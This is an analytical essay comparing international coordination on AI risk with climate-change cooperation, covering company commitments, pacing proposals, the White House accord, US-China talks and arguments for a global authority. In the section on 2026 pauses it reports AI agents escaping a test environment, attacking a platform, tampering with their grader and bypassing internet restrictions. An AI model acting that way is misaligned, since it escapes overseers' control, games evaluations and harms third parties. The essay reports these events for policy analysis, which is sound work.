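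Politics may prevent cooperation even if the payoffs favour it. Chatham House, a British research institute, judges cooperation on AI to be "near impossible" under present conditions and thinks durable rules may emerge only after a crisis. It argues that the United States, like a country with large oil reserves, has no incentive to constrain the industry it leads. Tan doubts that even a smaller disaster would help, because the winner would still take everything.

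### The case that AI is easier

Grace points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run leading AI companies and have all said that AI poses a huge danger to humanity. She asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause, given their wealth, ability and access to anyone whose help they might need. The leader of China would have to agree as well, and she asks why people assume that he can't be reached or would ignore a danger to his own country.

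A single meeting could include a larger share of the key decision-makers on AI than any climate negotiation could have included for climate change. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes a related advantage, which is that many people who build AI openly acknowledge its dangers, whereas for decades few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted that there was a climate problem.

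But Grace mostly asks questions, and some have plausible answers. The executives depend on investors who could replace them. If the leading companies stopped, those just behind would have a better chance of winning, so more people would have to agree. The executives may also mean different things by "danger". In the worked game, a developer can sincerely believe in a 4% risk of catastrophe and still do best by racing.

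Another argument for optimism is that developers bear much of their own risk. A catastrophe would kill their staff and families along with everyone else, and they would share in the benefits if AI were developed well. If so, each developer's interests should be fairly close to everyone's, and the usual description of the problem as a tragedy of the commons would be misleading. People who take this view suggested testing whether companies want everyone to slow down by checking whether they lobby for rules that would make it happen.

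The reply is that a company weighs only the risk it adds to what its competitors already create, while a small lead can decide whether it makes a fortune or goes bankrupt. This restates the 5.6-point rule. As for the test, Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for slowing the frontier in September 2026 and that several rival executives soon voiced support. This is some evidence against the claim that the companies do not want collective restraint, although a public statement commits a company to much less than a binding rule would.

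The optimists are right that self-interest can do more to limit AI risk than to limit CO2 emissions. The pessimists' best reply is that this works only if each developer believes the risk is fairly large and trusts the others to believe it too.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some researchers worry less about an AI escaping human control than about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as companies and governments hand more work and decisions to AI. This can happen without any single system malfunctioning. Blomquist and colleagues list the loss of meaningful human agency among the risks that cross all borders, and suggest treating human agency as a global public good.

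The incentives here are much closer to those of climate change. Suppose that replacing a department with AI saves a company $1 million a year and does $2 million of harm, spread over a country of 50 million people. The harm is 4 cents per person, too little for the company's owners to notice or for anyone to campaign over. Millions of employers and officials would be making such choices, so the main reason for optimism about AI, that only a handful of laboratories make the decisions, would no longer apply.

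Such harms would also have no obvious threshold. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that most damage from AI, including job losses and automated crime, increases gradually, just as each tenth of a degree of warming makes things a little worse. A company that adds slightly to a gradual harm does not expect to trigger a disaster, so it lacks the fear that might restrain a developer of superintelligence. The damage could also be hard to reverse, because skills and institutions are difficult to rebuild once people stop using them.

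Two differences from CO2 might make these harms easier to manage. A government that keeps human judges in its courts protects its own citizens, whatever other countries do, whereas most of the benefit of its emissions cuts goes abroad. Voters may also care more about these harms. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites a survey by Anthropic, Amodei's company, in which 64% of people worried about job losses and only 27% about misaligned AI.

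National rules would still face the problem that European steelmakers complain about. A country that limited automation in its factories could lose business to one that did not, and companies that profit from AI would have good reason to stress this. A pact among the leading developers would not solve the problem, because much of the harm would come from how other organisations use AI that is already on sale.

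## How AI developers and governments have coordinated so far

AI developers' actions since 2023 give some evidence of how large they think the risk is and whether they trust one another to hold back. They have made promises to governments, halted some of their own work and asked for rules that would also bind their competitors. Governments have mostly settled for voluntary arrangements, and talks between the United States and China are at an early stage.

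### What companies promised from 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangers before release and protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained AI. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

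These scores measure what companies disclose, which is only a rough guide to what they do. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reason not to publish how, and some of the signatories build few models of their own. A high score can also overstate the effect of the commitments. OpenAI might have tested its models even if it had promised nothing, much as Russia met its Kyoto target because its factories had closed. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments, which gave no one the job of monitoring them.

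At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that looked stricter. Each would define an intolerable level of risk and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own threshold, as countries choose their own climate pledges. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, later graded the resulting policies, found the thresholds vague, and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

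In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops, a careless one may take the lead. But if every developer adopts the same rule, there may be no pause at all. Suppose two companies each agree to pause at a certain level of danger, but only if they are six months ahead. If one leads by three months, neither pauses. They would do better to each promise to pause if the other does, since both could keep that promise even when neither is ahead.

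### Pauses in August and September 2026

Companies have sometimes stopped without waiting for others. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during an evaluation.

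OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. It paused again in late September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, and halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, suspended some hacking evaluations and riskier training for several weeks.

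These unilateral pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down while its rivals keep going. They are weaker evidence that developers will make sacrifices for everyone else's safety. Both companies' own systems had failed, exposing them to lawsuits and investigations, so stopping to fix the problem was partly in their own interest. The pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI began releasing its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, in the first week of September.

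### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies should slow improvements in AI capabilities until safety work could keep up, especially now that AI was helping to build its successors.

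Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps, described in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, Anthropic would act on its own by letting independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that this third step had four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

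Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. This is how conditional cooperators would behave, but Altman matched only the least demanding step. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents during training and testing, which is where the July attack began.

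#### Competition law

AI companies that slowed down together might break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as such an agreement. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver. By late October, plaintiffs had sued over the companies' alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Climate negotiators never had this problem because governments can make treaties with one another, whereas AI companies need a government's permission to cooperate on speed. The American government was unwilling to slow down.

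#### The two governments

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "whoever wins AI, wins". China's response was also hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance.

China had grounds to suspect that the slowdown was meant to keep it behind, because Amodei also wanted the United States to widen its lead through tighter chip controls.

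Verification is another obstacle. Amodei used Cold War missile limits as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. But satellites can count missiles, as The New Indian Express points out, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could see the difference, so the first step may matter more than it seems. China seems less likely to admit American evaluators, or the United States to admit Chinese ones.

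### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), and its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

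The accord does not slow AI development. On the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The AI accord now at least has deadlines, which the 2023 commitments mostly lacked. US officials and the companies that signed it met on 3 December and agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

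An auditor inside a company may learn more than the experts who review countries' reports under the Paris Agreement. But unlike a country under review, a company chooses and pays its auditor. Amodei's proposal has a similar weakness. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm paid that much may find it awkward to deliver a damning report.

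### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular talks followed. They tried again in September 2026 during trade talks. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, said the next round would take place in November.

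The announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents gave no starting date and did not settle which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) in the Greek technology magazine InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government.

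Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was more general, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks due that month or whether the leaders' meeting replaced it.

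The agreement on military decisions is worth having, but it resembles a climate pledge that a country would have met anyway. Few generals want to hand command to a machine, and Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained what counts as a "major" operation or how it would check the other's behaviour.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Joining the meeting and tightening the controls both make sense for a government that fears accidents but also wants to win. The controls have no close equivalent in climate policy, where no country can slow another's emissions by refusing to sell it one component.

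### Comparison with Paris pledges

| Act | Type | Who sets the target | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris pledge | Self-set, sometimes partly conditional | Each country | International experts and a committee | Bad publicity |
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | Voluntary | Companies and the White House | Nobody assigned | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Each company | Mostly the company itself | Bad publicity |
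| Anthropic's February 2026 policy | Conditional on its lead | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | Loss of trust |
| Pauses in August and September 2026 | Unilateral | Each company | Mostly the company itself | None set |
| Embedded evaluators | Unilateral at Anthropic, then matched by OpenAI | Each company | Outside evaluators | A critical report |
| White House accord, 2026 | Joint and voluntary | Companies and the White House | An auditor the company hires | Bad publicity |
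| US–China incident channel | Depends on both sides | Both governments | Nobody assigned | The other side may stop sharing |
| EU AI Act | Binding | EU lawmakers | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of world revenue for general-purpose models |

Most of these arrangements amount to pledges with less review than Paris provides. Under Paris, outsiders can at least compare a country's target with its emissions, because fuel use is fairly easy to measure. AI risk has no agreed unit, so a company can say it has kept risk at an acceptable level and nobody can easily prove otherwise. In the laboratory experiments on pledge-and-review, players had perfect information about one another's contributions, and review still made little clear difference.

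AI developers have one advantage over countries in coordinating, because they compete for staff and customers who can leave. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that these rivals then become more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that this happens but replies that Anthropic's own racing encourages others to race.

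### Binding rules and their opponents

The EU AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of the same company's revenue. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has required safety audits.

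These laws apply whatever other governments do, so they resemble the early Scandinavian carbon taxes more than a treaty. They have also met opposition at home. In 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to delay its AI Act by two years, and the EU later postponed the duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 12 to 16 months. The executives wanted to avoid costs and feared falling behind foreign competitors, so free riding and distributive conflict are as hard to separate here as they were for European steel.

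In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House has kept trying to override those laws, and its 2026 policy framework proposes replacing them with federal rules (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, put more than $100 million into a campaign fund against strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

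The AI industry is divided, and along different lines from the fossil fuel industry. Some of the largest developers want regulation that would bind them, while others in the industry, such as the heads of Nvidia and Meta, have played down the danger. Opponents of pacing say that leading companies like rules because newcomers could not afford to comply. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories already had a similar complaint in August, when the government kept its rulebook for frontier models private after meeting the major companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the federal competition agency, has warned against companies using safety concerns to win a "moat" against competitors.

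This suspicion may well be partly justified, but self-interest does not make a rule bad. DuPont backed controls on CFCs once it was well placed to sell the substitutes, and the ozone layer benefited. The rule still has to reduce the danger, though, and an audit requirement that only large companies can afford might limit competition without reducing the danger much.

Residents from both political parties have opposed new data centres near their homes, and in September technology executives agreed to offer more money for local schools or steps to reduce energy costs. These offers are side payments, like Germany's payments to coal regions, except that these would help AI companies expand.

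A federal law is possible. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, but Trump could still veto the bill.

### What this record says about the incentives

Executives' requests for binding limits don't show whether AI developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because limits on everyone would leave a developer better off in either game. A developer that was sure its rivals had stopped would stop too in a stag hunt, but would keep going in a prisoner's dilemma. No developer has yet been in that position, because none has been able to verify a rival's restraint.

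The record is also short. The first White House commitments are little more than three years old, whereas governments have been negotiating over the climate for more than thirty. The accord is ten weeks old, and none of its new deadlines has passed. The pauses lasted only weeks, so we can't tell from them whether a company would give up a year's lead or a large part of its revenue. All of this happened under an American president who opposes limits, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure to agree comes from the incentives and how much from one government's politics.

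### Proposals to copy climate institutions

Several proposals would model AI governance on the institutions that governments built for the climate. In 2024, researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on AI to which governments could add more detailed protocols, as they added the Kyoto Protocol to the climate convention. An AI version of the Paris Agreement would not go as far and would rely on pledge-and-review.

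The argument for an AI agreement modeled on Paris is that states would join it. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and a treaty without penalties might be the most the United States would accept. Such a treaty could also set common methods for testing models, which would make later, stricter agreements easier to verify.

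Self-set pledges like those in the Paris Agreement work best where every contribution helps a little, and they suit AI poorly to the extent that safety depends on the least careful developer. The agreement's five-year cycles are also too slow for AI. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A forum of nearly 200 governments that needs consensus would also give a veto to countries with no advanced AI, when an agreement between two governments would cover most of the leading developers.

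A scientific panel like the IPCC is a more modest idea and has made more progress. The technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for one in 2023. An international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has published reports on AI safety since 2024, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

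The main objections to an IPCC-style panel for AI are that it would be too slow and would lack evidence. The IPCC takes about six years to complete each round of reports, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, is produced much faster, but it still needed updates between yearly editions to keep up. Much of the best evidence about new AI models is inside the companies that make them, so a panel without access to it would learn about dangers late. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission.

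The IPCC has described the danger of climate change for over thirty years while emissions rose, so it is fair to doubt that a similar panel on AI would change much. An AI panel could have more influence, because a developer has more to fear from its own actions than an emitter does. But developers in both countries would have to trust it, and the government of the country where most of them are based opposed the UN's panel when it began.

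## Whether a global authority would have done better

A scientific panel can only advise governments, and a COP can act only when no party insists on objecting. Some writers think shared dangers call for a global guardian, a stronger authority that could enforce solutions on every state. The guardian might be a world government, a dominant country or an AI.

### From climate failure to a guardian

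The argument from the climate record runs as follows:

1. Some dangers arise because many people or states each gain by doing a little harm.
2. States left to themselves do not agree on limits in time, as the climate record suggests.
3. An authority that could compel every state would impose those limits.
4. So the world should create one before the next such danger arrives.

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the most careful version of this argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition,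 states cannot reliably prevent crimes, nobody can reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people have widely varying motives, with many acting largely out of self-interest. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom illustrates a type of danger that closely resembles climate change with a thought experiment called "worse global warming". The climate is several times more sensitive to CO2, so people face a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single emitter could cause the disaster, but each has a reason to contribute to it. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people,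 which is under $200 a year for someone who earns $20,000. If people became twice as altruistic and resisted any saving below 2%, this would help only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

A state that could enforce any environmental rule perfectly might still decline to adopt one, so better policing would not solve this problem. Bostrom concludes that a global institution could compel every state to do its part. Because emissions build up slowly, the institution could punish polluters afterwards and let a few escape. It would not have to watch people in their homes, which he thinks governments might need to do if anyone could make a doomsday weapon.

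Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question and offers no overall verdict on world government. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger global governance, but how strong a reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also warns that if people with a pernicious ideology took over a world government, political progress might end for good, because they might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

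The climate record plays only a small part in his case. He mentions it in a note, where he writes that efforts against warming do not inspire confidence about harder problems, and adds that the Montreal Protocol succeeded. He relies more on the example of nuclear weapons, where decades of fear on both sides of the Cold War produced only limited disarmament.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing the world becoming more vulnerable, and that extreme cases make a poor basis for law. His first point mainly addresses the fear that small groups can do more and more damage, and is a weak objection in the case of warming, which scientists have measured for decades. His second point is harder to answer, because a global authority created for fear of 20°C of warming would also govern a world that faced 3°C.

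### Suspending democracy

An older proposal would change governments from within. In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), the Australian doctor David Shearman and the philosopher Joseph Wayne Smith argued that liberal democracy could not deal with the environmental crisis and that experts should rule instead. They imagined a "supreme office of the biosphere", whose specially trained philosopher-ecologists would either govern or advise an authoritarian government.

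Lovelock said in 2010 that climate change might be as severe as a war, and that it might be necessary to "put democracy on hold for a while". Mossman (2019) recalls the remark in a New Statesman profile, and adds that two years later Lovelock said he had been "alarmist" about the climate. When a forecaster withdraws a forecast, a government that has suspended elections is under much less pressure to reconsider its policy than an elected one, which can be voted out.

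Suspending elections "for a while" is also poorly suited to cutting CO2, because emissions would have to reach net zero and stay there. If voters still opposed the cuts when elections resumed, they could elect a government to repeal them, as Australians did with their carbon price. An authoritarian government would therefore have to win people over in the meantime or stay in power indefinitely.

Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, makes a more qualified argument based on two levels of legitimacy. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways they find acceptable, which today usually means democracy and individual rights. The two are normally compatible but can conflict in an emergency. Mittiga thinks safety should then come first, because democracy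 is impossible without basic security. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when democratic governments restricted movement and postponed elections.

He argues that if democratic rules blocked urgently needed climate action, a government might legitimately limit meat eating, censor climate disinformation, take over energy companies or bar people with ties to polluting industries from public office. He suggests that a government should use such powers only if nothing else would work, only as far as the crisis requires, and only with a reasonable chance of success. He presents this as a warning about what delay could justify and says he is not endorsing authoritarianism. He also does not think that climate action alone makes a fully authoritarian government such as China's legitimate.

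Most countries would struggle to meet the requirement of a reasonable chance of success. A country that emits 2% of the world's CO2 cannot keep its citizens safe by cutting its own emissions, even under authoritarian rule. Suspending democracy might defeat a coal company at home, but it would not stop other countries from free riding. Mittiga's argument works better for a few very large emitters, or for measures that protect citizens from floods and heat.

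His examples of democracy getting in the way can also be read another way. In Washington State, one of those examples, voters rejected a carbon fee in 2018 after a campaign against it that cost more than $31 million, most of it paid by oil companies. The vote was democratic, but it also looks like a victory for organised groups that stood to lose from the fee. A government could weaken such groups' influence by limiting campaign spending, without giving up elections.

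ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* keeps Mittiga's terms but argues that Western states are not real democracies and have failed on climate because they have too little democracy. The argument has some merit, given how many voters say they want their governments to act. But it is hard to test if every failure counts as proof that a country was not democratic enough.

### Comparing democracies and autocracies

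For Mittiga, whether authoritarian governments do better on climate is an empirical question. He notes that nearly all wealthy democracies have responded inadequately, while some poorer authoritarian states have adopted strict policies. Examples from individual countries can support almost any conclusion. China emits more CO2 per person than the European Union, but India, a democracy, emits far less than either, mainly because it is poorer. Researchers therefore compare many countries and try to account for income and other differences.

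In 2009 Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer published a study of 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They measured political commitment, such as joining the climate treaties, separately from the level and trend of emissions. Democracies made stronger commitments, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. This resembles the gap between pledges and policies since Paris. The study covers only the early years of climate policy, before many commitments could have had much effect.

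Marina Povitkina studied 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democratic countries had lower CO2 emissions only where corruption was low. This may be because corruption stops governments from carrying out laws that voters want. But countries with little corruption also differ from others in many other ways, and statistical controls may not capture them all.

Neither result supports the hope that authoritarian rule would have reduced emissions, and they give only modest support to the opposite view. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, allows that democracies may do better on average but does not see regime type as the main constraint. It stresses that both democracies and autocracies vary widely and that fossil fuel interests can capture either. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) reports that authoritarian countries contribute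 a growing share of the world's emissions and that there is a notable gap in research on their climate politics.

In late 2014 China's central government handed the approval of new coal plants to the provinces. Mengjia Ren and colleagues later estimated that approvals then ran at about three times the earlier rate, and that provinces with larger coal industries tended to approve more. This suggests that central control had held back construction until Beijing gave it up, and that provinces followed their own interests even in a one-party state. Strict targets can also produce strange results. In 2010 some local officials cut power to factories and even homes to meet an energy-saving deadline.

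### What an enforcer would leave unsettled

A world authority would have one clear advantage over a national dictator, because it could stop countries from free riding. In the ten-country example, it could raise each country's payoff from 9.5 to 50. It would also end steelmakers' fear of rivals in countries without a carbon price.

But the ten countries in that example are identical, so they can disagree only about whether to cut emissions. Real countries would still have to decide who pays. In the earlier example of a rich bloc and a poor one, dividing the carbon budget by current emissions rather than by population was worth $6.25 trillion to the rich bloc. An authority could impose either division, but the losing bloc would have good reason to resist it, and an oil exporter might resist both.

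The European Union is the closest working example. Its law sets each member a binding 2030 target for emissions outside its main carbon market, such as those from cars and buildings. The required cuts from 2005 levels range from 10% for Bulgaria to 50% for Germany and a few other rich members. The European Commission can take governments that miss their targets to court. Members agreed to this only after hard bargaining, and poorer ones such as Poland also receive money from the sale of carbon permits. So an authority above national governments can enforce climate rules, but the EU first had to settle the conflict over how to share the burden, partly by paying the members that stood to lose.

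The United States is a less encouraging example. Its federal government has courts, taxes and police, and no state could opt out of a federal carbon tax, but Congress has never passed one. Fear of foreign competition is part of the reason, and a world authority would remove that fear. But coal companies and coal states would remain, and they would lobby the world authority.

A global authority might need military force to compel the United States, Russia or China to stop burning coal, much as the global institution in one of Bostrom's nuclear scenarios keeps its own arsenal in case a state tries to break out. A war to enforce a carbon budget could easily do more harm than the emissions it was meant to prevent.

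### An artificial guardian

Some writers look to machines instead of politicians. Mossman reports that by the age of 100 Lovelock thought people were unable, and possibly too dumb, to cool the planet by large-scale engineering without help from robots. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock expects intelligent machines to supersede humans. The machines would also need to keep the Earth cool because they would have to live on it too.

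One scheme he favoured was for aircraft to release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it would reflect sunlight. He thought that about 20 million tonnes would be enough. One large country could probably do this without the cooperation of others. The difficulty would be deciding who sets the temperature. Canada and Russia might prefer a warmer planet than India would, so cooling it would start another distributive conflict.

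Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, asks whether AI could save the planet and whether people would have to give up their political freedom in return. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that only an absolute ruler, his Leviathan, could save people from brutal and miserable lives. According to a review by Ritter (2022), Coeckelbergh asks whether the threat to human survival would justify a green Leviathan with global authority.

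Coeckelbergh steers away from authoritarian answers and does not propose a global authority. He argues that people think of freedom too narrowly, as merely the absence of interference. His later article, *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (2023), discusses nudging (steering people's choices by changing how the options appear) and warns of green authoritarianism. A broader idea of freedom might make some climate rules easier to accept, but a government would still have to decide what to do about people who refuse to follow them.

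AI can help enforce an agreement. Researchers already use it with satellite images to estimate emissions from individual power stations, which makes cheating harder to hide. It could also work out the cheapest way to meet a target. But even if AI calculated both divisions of the carbon budget, it could not prove that either was fair, and the bloc that lost could reasonably question whether its programmers were impartial.

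Handing power to an AI would also risk misalignment, and a system able to compel every state would be very hard to correct if its goals turned out to be wrong. Governments that do not trust one another to develop AI safely would have to agree on which AI to obey.

### Many centres instead of one

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, argued that people can protect what they share without an outside authority. She had studied Swiss villagers who managed alpine pastures and Spanish farmers who shared irrigation water. Many such groups had lasted for centuries by making their own rules and watching one another.

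In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Ostrom applied this to climate change. She recommended a polycentric approach, in which cities, regions, countries and groups of countries act at the same time without a single authority above them. As in Hale's catalytic cooperation, local benefits give people reasons to act before the world agrees. Smaller groups can also monitor one another more easily and build trust. Different places can try different policies and learn which work.

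Some American states, for example, created carbon markets without needing federal permission. After President Bush rejected Kyoto, a group of north-eastern states set one up for power stations, which began in 2009, and California later started its own. Ostrom accepted that leakage, inconsistent rules and free riding were real problems for her approach, but thought waiting for a global solution was worse.

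The usual reply is that this has been too slow. In a 2018 analysis, several research institutes estimated that if nearly 6,000 cities and regions and more than 2,000 companies all kept their promises, emissions in 2030 would be 1.5 to 2.2 billion tonnes lower than under national policies alone. UNEP's path requires a cut of about 10 billion tonnes between 2025 and 2030. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but voluntary local action on that scale would fall far short.

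The atmosphere also differs from Ostrom's best cases, such as the Swiss villages where people knew one another and could keep outsiders off the pasture. She and four colleagues warned in 1999 that lessons from local commons would be hard to apply globally, because far more people are involved and there is only one planet to experiment on. Still, overlapping efforts should be judged against what states actually achieved in those years, and the global treaties were slow too. Such efforts at least reduce emissions while negotiators argue, though they would offer less protection against weakest-link dangers such as an engineered disease.

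### Whether a guardian would be easier to agree on

States would have to create a global authority without one already in place to compel them. In the ten-country example, suppose nine countries set up an authority that makes its members cut emissions for their joint benefit. Each member gets 41.5. The tenth country gets 81.5 if it stays out and only 50 if it joins, so it has the same incentive to stay out as it would with an ordinary treaty. The nine could use tariffs to push it in, but if they were willing to do that, they could use the same tariffs to enforce an ordinary climate treaty.

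A guardian would also require a greater commitment from countries than a treaty does. A country can leave the Paris Agreement on a year's notice, but an authority that members could leave so easily could not enforce much. Suppose a country gains 40.5 from full cooperation and sees a 10% chance that the authority will abuse its power. It should refuse to join if it thinks the abuse would do harm equivalent to a loss of more than 405. A treaty that covered only emissions would carry much less of this risk.

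In 1946 the United States proposed something close to a global authority over atomic energy. Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would have controlled dangerous atomic activities, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. In 1968 governments agreed on the much weaker Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five powers keep their weapons, and nearly every country has since joined. One case from the start of the Cold War is not conclusive, but it is consistent with the expectation that states will accept a narrow agreement more readily than a powerful authority.

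Bostrom's best reply is that hold-outs and domestic opposition can delay an agreement for decades, and a new danger may allow only a few years. One authority, created in advance, could deal with many dangers without a new negotiation for each. States might also agree more easily before they know which of them will bear the burden. But creating the authority that early would require them to give up the most power before they saw much reason to. Even the EU, whose members are neighbours with similar governments, took more than fifty years to get from a common market in coal and steel to a common carbon market.

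A global authority could arise without general consent if one country grew strong enough to impose its will on the others. Bostrom writes that this would in theory be enough for his purposes. Since 1992 the most likely candidate has been the United States, which rejected Kyoto and has left the Paris Agreement twice. China, the other plausible candidate, still depends heavily on coal. A country able to make every state cut emissions could also let emissions rise.

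Bostrom suggests that people who want to protect civilisation might start with partial measures in the fields where disaster seems most likely, such as tighter controls on dangerous biological research. States have accepted limited authority of this kind in the ozone treaty, which lets a two-thirds majority bind the rest. Although giving up a veto over a few industrial chemicals is a much smaller concession than giving it up over energy, states did so without a world government.
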